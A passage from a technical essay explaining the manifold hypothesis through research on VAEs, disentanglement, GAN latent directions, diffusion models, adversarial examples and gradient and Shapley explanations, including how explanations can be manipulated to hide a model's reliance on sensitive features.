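A step in latent space can also combine several latent variables. A *singular value decomposition* of the Jacobian finds the step of length one that changes the output most, then the most effective step perpendicular to it, and so on. These steps are the Jacobian's *singular vectors*, and the sizes of the resulting changes are its *singular values*. In probabilistic PCA the singular values are the values of w, which are 1.73, 0.71 and 0 for the three components when σ² = 1. Since every latent variable has a variance of one, a singular value is roughly the standard deviation of the output along one local direction of the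 manifold.

The singular values also determine how precise the code is. For a nearly linear decoder, an identity in Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (1 + singular value² / (βσ²))

With a squared singular value of 3 and βσ² = 1, this is 0.25, as in the table for probabilistic PCA.

In *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, Galperin and Köthe (2025) accept the rule of thumb from the first section and extend PCA's ranking to nonlinear models. They measure a latent variable's importance by the average logarithm of the length of its Jacobian column. They tested this measure mainly on *normalizing flows*, networks that run in both directions and have as many latent variables as the data have dimensions.

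In one test, the data lay near a 10-dimensional doughnut-like surface in a 20-dimensional space, so the correct ranking was known. A flow trained only to match the data distribution ranked its latent directions almost equally. When Galperin and Köthe added a penalty that pushes the columns of the Jacobian toward being perpendicular, the ranking matched the correct one. So a model can fit the data without its latent variables having a useful order.

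Their experiments on 240,000 handwritten digits show two ways in which a ranking can mislead:

- Earlier researchers had trained a flow that learns the variance of each latent variable, and found a sudden drop after 22 dimensions. Galperin and Köthe reproduced the drop, but the ranking by Jacobian declined gradually. Some latent variables with negligible variance still changed the digits in meaningful ways. This can happen because a latent variable with a standard deviation of 0.01 matters a great deal if the decoder magnifies it 1,000 times.
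- They trained other flows to rebuild each image from its first 10, 20 or 100 latent variables. The ranking then had a sharp bend after 10, 20 or 100 dimensions. The β-VAEs also had a sharp bend, at a position that moved to fewer dimensions as β increased.

An elbow in the ranking is weak evidence of the data's dimension, because the training objective can create one at any position.

### Why VAEs line up with local principal components

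A linear autoencoder finds the subspace of the top principal components but not the components themselves. Lucas and colleagues proved that a linear VAE finds the components too, provided their variances differ. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) explained why nonlinear VAEs do something similar locally.

The cause is a shortcut that researchers adopted mainly for convenience. The encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, so the noise can't be correlated between them. The decoder passes this noise on to the output, where it adds an expected squared error of

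Σ (length of Jacobian column j)² × s²ⱼ

The information cost limits how small the noise variances can be. For latent variables in active use, it roughly fixes their product. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a decoder that turns two latent variables, x and y, into three outputs:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The squared column lengths are 50 for x and 3 for y. If the noise variances must multiply to 1, the lowest error for these axes is 2√(50 × 3), or 24.5, with much less noise on x than on y. Turning the latent axes by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest error to 52.4. The rotated code contains the same information, but both latent variables now need to be precise. The lowest error for any rotation is about 23.2, reached by turning the original axes by about 5 degrees, which makes the two columns perpendicular.

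The error is generally lowest when the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular, so that each latent variable follows one singular vector. The latent variables then act like principal components of the data around each point.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the noise be correlated between latent variables, which removes the effect. They used dSprites, simple images of white shapes with known position, size, rotation and type. On a measure of how far the columns are from perpendicular, the β-VAE scored 0.76, the version with correlated noise 1.73 and a random decoder 1.86. On MNIST the alignment was much weaker, with scores of 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with correlated noise and 2.11 for a random decoder.

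Allen's identity helps explain why the alignment is unreliable. It constrains the Jacobian only on average over the region that the noisy codes cover. It also contains a second term, from the decoder's curvature, which can cancel part of the first. A larger β spreads the codes out, so the constraint applies over a wider region. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, the alignment broadly improved as β rose, but Galperin and Köthe found no meaningful improvement on handwritten digits.

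Even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee meaningful axes. Moving a round white dot to the right changes the image by the same amount as moving it up, so the two columns have equal length. Latent variables that move the dot along the two diagonals would also have perpendicular columns and the same error, but neither would match horizontal or vertical position.

### Data alone can't identify meaningful axes

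A code is *disentangled* if each latent variable controls one underlying factor, such as an object's size or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find such a code from unlabeled data without further assumptions.

The argument is easiest to see with two independent, normally distributed latent variables. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that each mix the original two but have the same joint distribution. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images, so we can't tell the two models apart however many images we have. The proof also covers other distributions. For example, we can convert uniformly distributed variables into normal ones, rotate them and convert them back.

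The methods could still work on real data despite the theorem, because the networks and training procedures might favour the right axes. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants, six settings for each, 50 random starting points and seven data sets with known factors. They scored each model for disentanglement with six measures.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, and a good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

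They also looked for a way to pick out good models without labels. Reconstruction error, information cost and similar quantities did not reliably predict disentanglement scores. Settings that scored well on one data set beat or tied a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of comparisons on a different data set with the same measure, and in 54.9% when the measure also changed.

A high score may also mean less than it appears to. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the measures don't always identify the same codes as disentangled. Disentangled codes did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task in either version.

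### Replies to the impossibility result

The theorem allows success if we assume enough about how the factors affect the data. Several researchers have proposed that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions. This assumption rules out most of the scrambled codes, because the columns of the Jacobian usually stop being perpendicular when the factors are mixed. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) turned the assumption into a training penalty, the sum of the squared dot products between the columns.

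The dot example shows that perpendicular columns aren't enough. Allen also requires that each latent variable's singular value not depend on the other latent variables. If the true process and the learned decoder both satisfy these two conditions, and the model matches the data distribution, the learned factors are the true ones up to order and sign, except in special cases where the density has no unique axes.

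That result assumes that the true factors are independent. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced independence with the condition that every combination of factor values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. They also needed a technical condition that excludes effects visible only when several factors change together.

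Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. Flows with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular columns fitted the data equally well. Only those with the penalty recovered the factors, often almost perfectly, and they did about as well when the factors were correlated as when they were independent. But the researchers generated the data with perpendicular effects, so the experiment confirms the theorem without testing whether real factors have perpendicular effects.

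In a second experiment, on images, Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE's encoder a more flexible form of noise, which removes the pressure towards perpendicular columns. The average score on one common measure of disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on a set of pictures of three-dimensional shapes. This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' test of correlated noise.

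The conditions still don't always give one natural answer. Suppose the images show a bright vertical bar on a dark background. We can describe the bar by the positions of its left and right edges, or by its centre and width. Moving the left edge and moving the right edge change different pixels, so their effects are perpendicular. Moving the centre brightens one side and darkens the other, while widening the bar brightens both, so these effects are perpendicular too. Both descriptions are meaningful to people, but which one Simon and colleagues' condition selects depends on the images. It selects the edges if the collection contains every combination of left and right positions within two separate ranges, and the centre and width if it contains every combination of those.

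### PCA inside image generators

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns latent variables into images, and a classifier, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to make the classifier fail. A GAN has no encoder, so researchers look for useful directions after training.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found latent directions with ordinary PCA. In StyleGAN2, a generator they studied on faces, cats and cars, a first network converts the latent variables into 512 intermediate numbers, whose variance differs by direction. They sampled many sets of these numbers, ran PCA on them, and moved along each component to see how the image changed. For BigGAN, another generator, they ran PCA on the activations of an early layer and then worked out which changes in the latent variables produced each component.

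In the models tested, large changes in layout and viewpoint appeared only in about the first 20 components. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 components were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 controlled subtle but perceptible changes.

Härkönen and colleagues judged the directions mainly by eye. In one comparison, they fixed the first eight components of a cat picture and randomised the other 504. The pose stayed about the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed. This shows that the top-ranked directions have large effects, but eight random directions out of 512 hold only about 1.6% of the variance on average, so they were unlikely to have much effect. In a stronger check, they compared their directions with edits that other researchers had found using labeled images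 or trained classifiers. Several matched closely, although some had more side effects.

Many high-variance components mixed several concepts:

- For faces, the second component combined head rotation with gender. Applying it only to the first three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation.
- Making a car more "sporty" also put it on an open road, while a "family" car appeared in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the typical background of marketing photographs.
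- Rotating a dog often opened its mouth.
- One end of the gender direction tended to put a microphone in front of the person.

Some later components gave unusually precise control. The eleventh changed hair colour when applied to only two layers, and the twelfth changed the height of the hair above the forehead.

The variance also depended on how people had prepared the training images. None of the components moved a face sideways, because the training photographs were aligned. In a collection of unaligned snapshots, position could easily be one of the largest sources of variance.

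Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) confirmed in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* that PCA edits can be highly entangled. They got better, less entangled edits from *independent component analysis*, which looks for directions that are statistically independent instead of those with the most variance.

### Jacobian directions in image generators

PCA gives one set of directions for the whole model, while the Jacobian gives a set for each image. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, moved through a GAN's latent space by repeatedly taking a small step along a chosen singular vector, then recalculating the Jacobian. In a model that generates bedrooms, following the top direction turned the camera while the contents of the room stayed the same.

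The top direction did not have a fixed meaning, though. When Ramesh and colleagues followed it from four faces, it turned the head of the first and changed the gender of the second, the hair length of the third and the hair colour of the fourth. In a model of simple shapes, a single path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged it and began to rotate it. The researchers judged these changes by looking at the images, which usually varied in only one or two respects at a time.

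In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) ranked latent directions in several GANs, including StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, by how fast the image changed along them. They measured change with a neural network that approximates human judgements of similarity, instead of by pixel differences. This affects the ranking, since a slight shift of a fine texture changes many pixels but is hard for a person to see.

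In every model, a few directions accounted for most of the change in the image, and the rates of change (measured in squared distance) differed across directions by a factor of between 100,000 and 10 billion. The top directions often had clear interpretations, such as which way the head faced, its size or the person's age. Lower ones changed the background, the shading or tiny details. When Wang and Ponce showed people changes along the bottom directions, more than half saw no difference.

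Sampling random directions does not reveal this inequality, because the rate of change along a random direction is a weighted average of the rates along all the singular vectors. Most random directions therefore look about equally effective. In BigGAN, the rates for singular vectors covered more than six orders of magnitude, while the rates for random directions had a standard deviation of less than one order of magnitude.

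Wang and Ponce also found that directions with large effects at one point usually had large effects elsewhere. In BigGAN, the correlation between the logarithms of the rates at different points averaged 0.93. For the original latent variables of the StyleGAN models, it was 0.64 to 0.73. A direction can keep a large effect while the kind of change it makes varies from one image to another, so this finding is compatible with that of Ramesh and colleagues.

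The bottom directions also make it hard to compare meaningful directions by the angle between them. If a large step with no visible effect is added to a direction that ages a face, the result is a very different direction that changes the face in the same way. Wang and Ponce removed a large component from directions that earlier researchers had found, and the edits kept the same meaning.

Several studies have tried to count a GAN's important directions by separating its singular values from noise. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) compared the singular values with those of a random matrix with the same mean and standard deviation, as in noise tests for PCA. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) found that this kind of noise model fits poorly because the smallest singular value is about a billionth of the largest. It therefore adjusted the singular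 values with a threshold before estimating the dimension, and the estimate depends on that threshold.

### What a diffusion model keeps and removes

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. Its network trains like a denoising autoencoder, so the best output is the input plus s² times the score, where s² is the variance of the added noise.

*Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) works out the score for data that lie exactly on a flat surface. It splits into a part that runs along the surface and a perpendicular part equal to

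−(perpendicular distance vector) / s²

Multiplying this by s² and adding it to the input cancels the perpendicular distance. The network therefore removes all movement in normal directions, whatever the noise level. In tangent directions, it keeps the same fraction as a denoising autoencoder, λ/(λ + s²) for normally distributed data.

Probabilistic PCA gives the same fraction. A component with clean variance 3 and noise variance 1 has a total variance of 4 and a posterior variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.75 as signal. But a diffusion model is trained at many noise levels, so it has no single cut-off.

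These fractions are the eigenvalues of the denoising network's Jacobian, so they reveal which directions are tangent. Suppose the surface has two tangent directions with variances of 1 and 0.01:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Fraction kept, variance 1 | Fraction kept, variance 0.01 | Fraction kept, normal direction | Sum of the fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
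| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 |

As the noise shrinks, the sum approaches the true dimension of two. At a higher noise level, the network treats the low-variance tangent direction almost like a normal direction. Generation runs from high noise to low noise, so the high-variance direction forms first.

Stanczuk and colleagues proved that the score also points more directly toward a curved manifold as the noise level falls. Their method for estimating dimension was more accurate than standard estimators in tests on data of known dimension.

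Tangent directions found this way need not be meaningful. Suppose that digit images with 784 pixels contain independent camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every pixel. When the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network keeps about 4% of movement in a direction that contains only camera noise. When the added noise falls to 0.01, it keeps 80%, and nearly all 784 directions look tangent. This is correct behavior, because camera noise is part of the data the network learned to reproduce. Stopping at a higher noise level would give a lower dimension count, but it would also remove any real feature as faint as the camera noise.

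## Image classifiers and their explanations depend on directions off the data manifold

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. In images, the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first reported such images for deep networks in 2013.

To find one, an attacker usually sets a limit ε on how much each pixel may change, then searches for the change δ that raises the classifier's loss the most:

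maximise loss(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect on a classifier's score because they add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 784 pixel values, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

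Many researchers used the manifold hypothesis to explain adversarial examples. They argued that the altered images leave the manifold, where training does not determine how the classifier behaves. For example, a corner pixel may be zero in every training image. The weights that connect it to the network then never affect the output during training, so they keep their random starting values unless the training method shrinks all weights. An attacker can exploit these weights by brightening the pixel.

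### Attacks on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this explanation in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), using images whose manifold they knew. They generated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, scaling and slanting. Their adversarial attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. It was nearly always the original image, so the attack had moved almost exactly perpendicular to the manifold. They got the same result on handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

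A random change would also point mostly off the manifold, though. A random direction in d dimensions has about √(k/d) of its length along a given k-dimensional surface. With the letter and font fixed, the generated images form a 6-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space, so a random direction has only about 9% of its length along it. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary attacks aren't especially aligned with the manifold, but it doesn't show that they are less aligned with it than random changes are.

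Stutz and colleagues also attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold, by changing latent variables instead of pixels. For real data, they trained a separate image generator for each class to approximate its manifold. These attacks fooled the classifier too, although they were harder to find. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. Such an image is an adversarial example only if it still belongs to its original class, because a classifier is correct to label an 8 as a 0 once it has been changed into a 0.

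They trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared the two kinds of attack:

- As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. These adversarial examples are realistic images, so getting them wrong is much like an ordinary test error.
- Ordinary attacks succeeded about equally often whatever the test error. More data made the classifiers more accurate without making them more robust.

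*Adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, improved robustness against ordinary attacks but needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy. Training with on-manifold examples reduced test error, especially when data were scarce. The benefit was smaller on photographs of clothing, where the generators approximated the manifold less well.

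### Signal that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. It defines a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation with small changes to the image. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it.

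Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly until a standard classifier labels it as a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. If the alterations were only quirks of the original classifier, the new one should do no better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10's ten classes. It did much better, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got similar results when they repeated the experiment:

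| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. When the new label is random, the alteration might leave a faint visible trace of the new class, and a follow-up analysis did find a small amount of such leakage. When every dog image is relabeled as a cat, learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, yet the classifier still beat chance by a wide margin.

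This result limits how much the off-manifold explanation can account for. If a faint pattern predicts the class of unaltered photographs, real photographs vary along it, so it isn't strictly off the manifold. An approximate manifold, built from a generator or a few neighbouring images, can easily miss such a pattern, and an attack that uses it will then appear to leave the manifold.

### Low variance can make a direction both useful and fragile

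Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. The best classifier then weights each independent direction by the gap between the class averages divided by the noise variance, so low-variance directions can get very large weights.

Suppose that cats and dogs differ in ear shape and fur texture. Ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a noise variance of 1. Fur texture averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a noise variance of 0.0025. Ear shape accounts for 99.4% of the total variance, but it classifies only 84% of animals correctly, against 97.7% for texture. The best classifier computes

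ear shape + 40 × fur texture

and predicts "cat" if the result is positive. An average cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker changes its texture by 0.2, a tenth of the usual gap in ear shape between cats and dogs, the score becomes 1 − 4 = −3.

In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as assuming more noise in every direction, and more so as the attacker's limit rises. At one moderate strength, their formula reduces the weights to 0.84 for ear shape and 0.85 for texture:

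| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered animals | Accuracy after the most damaging change of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 9% |
| Adversarially trained | 86% | 79% |

Like the gap between temperature and dew point in Jolliffe's cloud data, texture varies little but predicts well. It is useful because it has little noise, but its small scale makes it easy to attack. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely more on the high-variance direction, as the rule of thumb assumes, but lowers its accuracy by about 12 points.

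### The debate since 2019

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes, and later work has mostly examined how much their theory leaves out. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than unrelated artefacts of the data set.

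*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had also rebuilt the training images to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust classifier. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 42.2% for pixel changes of up to 3/255, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%.

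*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues disagree. They rebuilt the images again from the features of the network trained on the "robust" images, and the results looked like images rebuilt from an ordinary network. They concluded that the network had found non-robust features that the experiment had failed to remove from the "robust" images.

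Crawford and colleagues' main proposal is that there are two kinds of adversarial example. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If an altered image also changes the outputs of these networks, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data. If their outputs barely change, the attack has found a flaw specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*.

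Networks learn almost nothing from training on bugs. When the relabelling experiment was repeated with alterations designed not to affect the other networks, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels, and from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed ones. Bugs are also fragile. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, about 86% of the images with bugs got their original label back, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong label.

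The share of successful attacks that barely affect the other networks falls as the attacks get larger. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it was 64% at a pixel-change limit of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a network to be insensitive to small changes in its weights, cut the share at 1/255 to 28%. Adversarial training roughly quadrupled the pixel change needed to alter the shared patterns, but sharpness-aware minimisation did not increase it.

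We would expect bugs in directions that training leaves undetermined, because networks with different random starting weights would have different blind spots there. But a blind spot that several networks share does not necessarily come from the data, since networks of the same design could share one for other reasons. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original attacks. This fits the idea that the designs pick up the same patterns.

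### Noise in proportion to local variance

*Randomized smoothing* is a way of proving that small changes can't alter a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel and a share p of the copies receive that answer, no change shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

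This noise is equal in all directions, most of which lead off the manifold. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead runs local PCA on the 500 training images closest to the input, and adds noise along each component in proportion to its variance. The guarantee then covers an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where the neighbours vary most.

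They tested this on a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of faces. The table gives the *certified accuracy*, the percentage of faces that the method classifies correctly with a guarantee. At the same σ, ordinary noise is more than six times larger overall than the new noise, so Niazi and colleagues added two controls with the same average size as the new noise:

| σ | Ordinary noise | Equal noise in every direction, matched in size | Equal noise within the neighbours' directions, matched in size | Noise scaled by local variance |
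|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 69 | 72 |

The 45% in the ordinary-noise column comes largely from a classifier that labels nearly every face "not smiling". At σ = 1, limiting the noise to the neighbours' directions raises certified accuracy from 47% to 82%, and scaling the noise by variance adds only 4 points, or four of the 100 test faces. Staying near the manifold therefore matters much more in this test than ranking the directions within it.

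The guarantee doesn't cover most ordinary adversarial examples. Five hundred neighbours span at most 499 of the image's 150,528 dimensions, and the guarantee covers no change in the rest. It also covers only small changes in low-variance directions. In the example of cats and dogs, it would extend about 13 times further along ear shape than along fur texture, the direction in which the classifier is most fragile. Niazi and colleagues aim for robustness to natural variation, not to attackers.

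Natural variation can also change the correct answer. The scaled noise altered the faces' smiles, which the classifier has to detect. If a smile disappears and the classifier's answer stays the same, the classifier is stable but wrong. A guarantee based only on variance allows such cases, whereas Stutz and colleagues exclude them by requiring that the altered image still belong to its original class.

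### Two functions with the same outputs and different gradients

A common way to explain a classifier's answer is to compute the *input gradient*, the rate at which the score for a class changes with each pixel. People usually display it as a heat map, where brighter pixels affect the score more.

A function's gradient measures its response in every direction, including those in which the data never vary. As in the first section's example, two functions can agree on all the data but respond differently to a variable that is always zero. If all the data lie on the x-axis, f = x and g = x + 100y give the same outputs on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 100). An explanation based on the gradient would show that f ignores y and that g depends almost entirely on it. This is accurate for g, but it doesn't help explain g's outputs on real data, where y is always zero.

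In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) considered any classifier with bounded derivatives and data on a d-dimensional manifold in D dimensions. They proved that, for any heat map, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the whole manifold but whose gradient differs from the heat map by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

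The proof shows that we can extend a function from a manifold to the surrounding space with any slopes in the D − d normal directions, so those slopes can match the heat map exactly. The d tangent slopes can't change, because the outputs on the manifold determine them. After rescaling so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each tangent slope contributes a squared error of at most 1, so the average over all D directions is at most d/D.

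The strength of this result depends on the intrinsic dimension. With 13 dimensions for MNIST, the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates, the bound is 13/784, or about 0.017. With the diffusion-based method's estimate of 152 dimensions for the digit 9, the bound is 0.19. A bound that large is nearly useless, because even a blank heat map is always within 0.25 of any target on this scale.

Anders and colleagues also give an example of how someone could abuse this. A bank scores loan applicants with

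0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third variable, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, and a gradient explanation gives the impression that gender hardly matters.

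This trick requires the data to lie almost exactly on the manifold. If an applicant's recorded taxes differ from 0.4 times their income by 0.001, the new score changes by 1, about as much as the gender term contributes. There is less room for manipulation along normal directions in which the data vary slightly.

In practice, changing a classifier's behavior off the data manifold can alter its explanations while barely affecting its accuracy. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing a heat map in the shape of the number 42. The new heat maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

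Their remedy is to project the gradient onto the tangent directions, which removes the part that training left undetermined. In the loan example, the original and altered scores then have the same gradient: 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. The projected heat maps of the image classifiers were also much harder to manipulate, even when the researchers retrained the network to change them. The projection is only as accurate as the estimated tangent directions. Estimating them for CIFAR-10 took an autoencoder and about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Mackey and colleagues have since shown that a method for reading language-model activations depends on off-manifold behaviour in the same way.

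### Do tangent explanations make more sense to people?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether heat maps look more meaningful the closer they are to the tangent directions. They scored each heat map by dividing the length of its projection onto the tangent directions by its full length, so a purely tangent heat map scores 1 and a purely normal one scores 0. They generated digit images with a variational autoencoder so that they would know the true manifold. The autoencoder had 10 latent variables and the images had 1,024 pixels, so a random heat map would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

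The gradient of an ordinary classifier scored 0.31. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value raised the score to 0.40, perhaps partly because this sets the gradient to zero in the dark background, where the images never vary. The squared score is the share of the gradient's squared length that is tangent to the data manifold, which is only 10% for the plain gradient and 16% for the modified one.

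Participants in a user study compared pairs of heat maps without knowing what they were:

- For CIFAR-10 photographs, they chose the modified gradient as better at highlighting the object 217 times in 300 comparisons, and the plain gradient 36 times. The average scores were 0.43 and 0.27.
- For digits, they judged the tangent part of a heat map more structured than the normal part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never the reverse.
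- When the pair consisted of two different heat maps for the same digit, they chose the one with the higher score 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average scores were close (0.38 and 0.32).

These results show that tangent heat maps look better, but not that they describe the classifier better. Tangent directions are realistic changes to an image, so even a random heat map made of them looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. Bordt and colleagues point this out, and therefore treat closeness to the tangent directions as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. An image may also contain a second object that is irrelevant to its class, and moving that object is a tangent direction too.

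Whether an explanation needs to lie close to the data manifold's tangent space depends on its purpose. Bordt and colleagues would not count a direction normal to the manifold as an explanation, even if the classifier were highly sensitive to it. That makes sense when explaining an answer to a patient or a loan applicant. But someone checking how a classifier could fail needs the normal part of the gradient, because it contains the information an attacker would use. Projecting it away would make a fragile classifier look safe.

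Bordt and colleagues also measured how the score changes during training. Before training, the gradient was no closer to the tangent directions than a random vector. It moved rapidly towards them in the first steps, then drifted away as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the drift, and the final score was 0.68 instead of 0.31. This fits the cats and dogs example, in which adversarial training reduced the classifier's reliance on directions where small changes have large effects. Even with adversarial training, more than half of the gradient's squared length was still normal to the manifold.

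High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's gradients stay tangent to the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed a data set on which a network reaches 100% test accuracy while its gradient is tangent to the manifold for almost half of the data and normal to it for almost half. Ordinary training produces this result, without the manipulation used in Anders and colleagues' examples.

### Shapley values and the choice of replacement

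*Shapley values* are another way to explain a model's output, and they don't use gradients. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. To apply them to a model, we add the input features one at a time and record how much each changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

The model needs a complete input at every step, so we must fill in the features we haven't added yet. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The usual *off-manifold* method takes the missing values from other data points, regardless of the features already present. The *on-manifold* method draws them from the values that occur together with those features.

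Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and are 1 or −1 equally often. The three models below give the same output for all real data. For the data point (1, 1), the credit that goes to x₁ and x₂ is:

| Model | Off-manifold | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 101 and −100 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Off-manifold Shapley values depend on the model's formula, while on-manifold values depend only on how the model behaves on real data. When the model is just x₁, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals in the on-manifold calculation that x₁ is also 1, so whichever feature is revealed first gets all the credit. Each feature is first in half the orderings, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

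Frye and colleagues showed that off-manifold values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for using the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The off-manifold value for sex fell to zero in the new version, while the on-manifold values were similar for both.

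The two methods also differ when the correct explanation is known. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally agree, and made outliers by reversing five of them. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation should rank the five reversed features highest. Off-manifold values got this wrong in a quarter of cases when the noise was smallest and in two-thirds when it was largest. On-manifold values made far fewer errors. The off-manifold method went wrong because it combined features from different data points, which produced new outliers.

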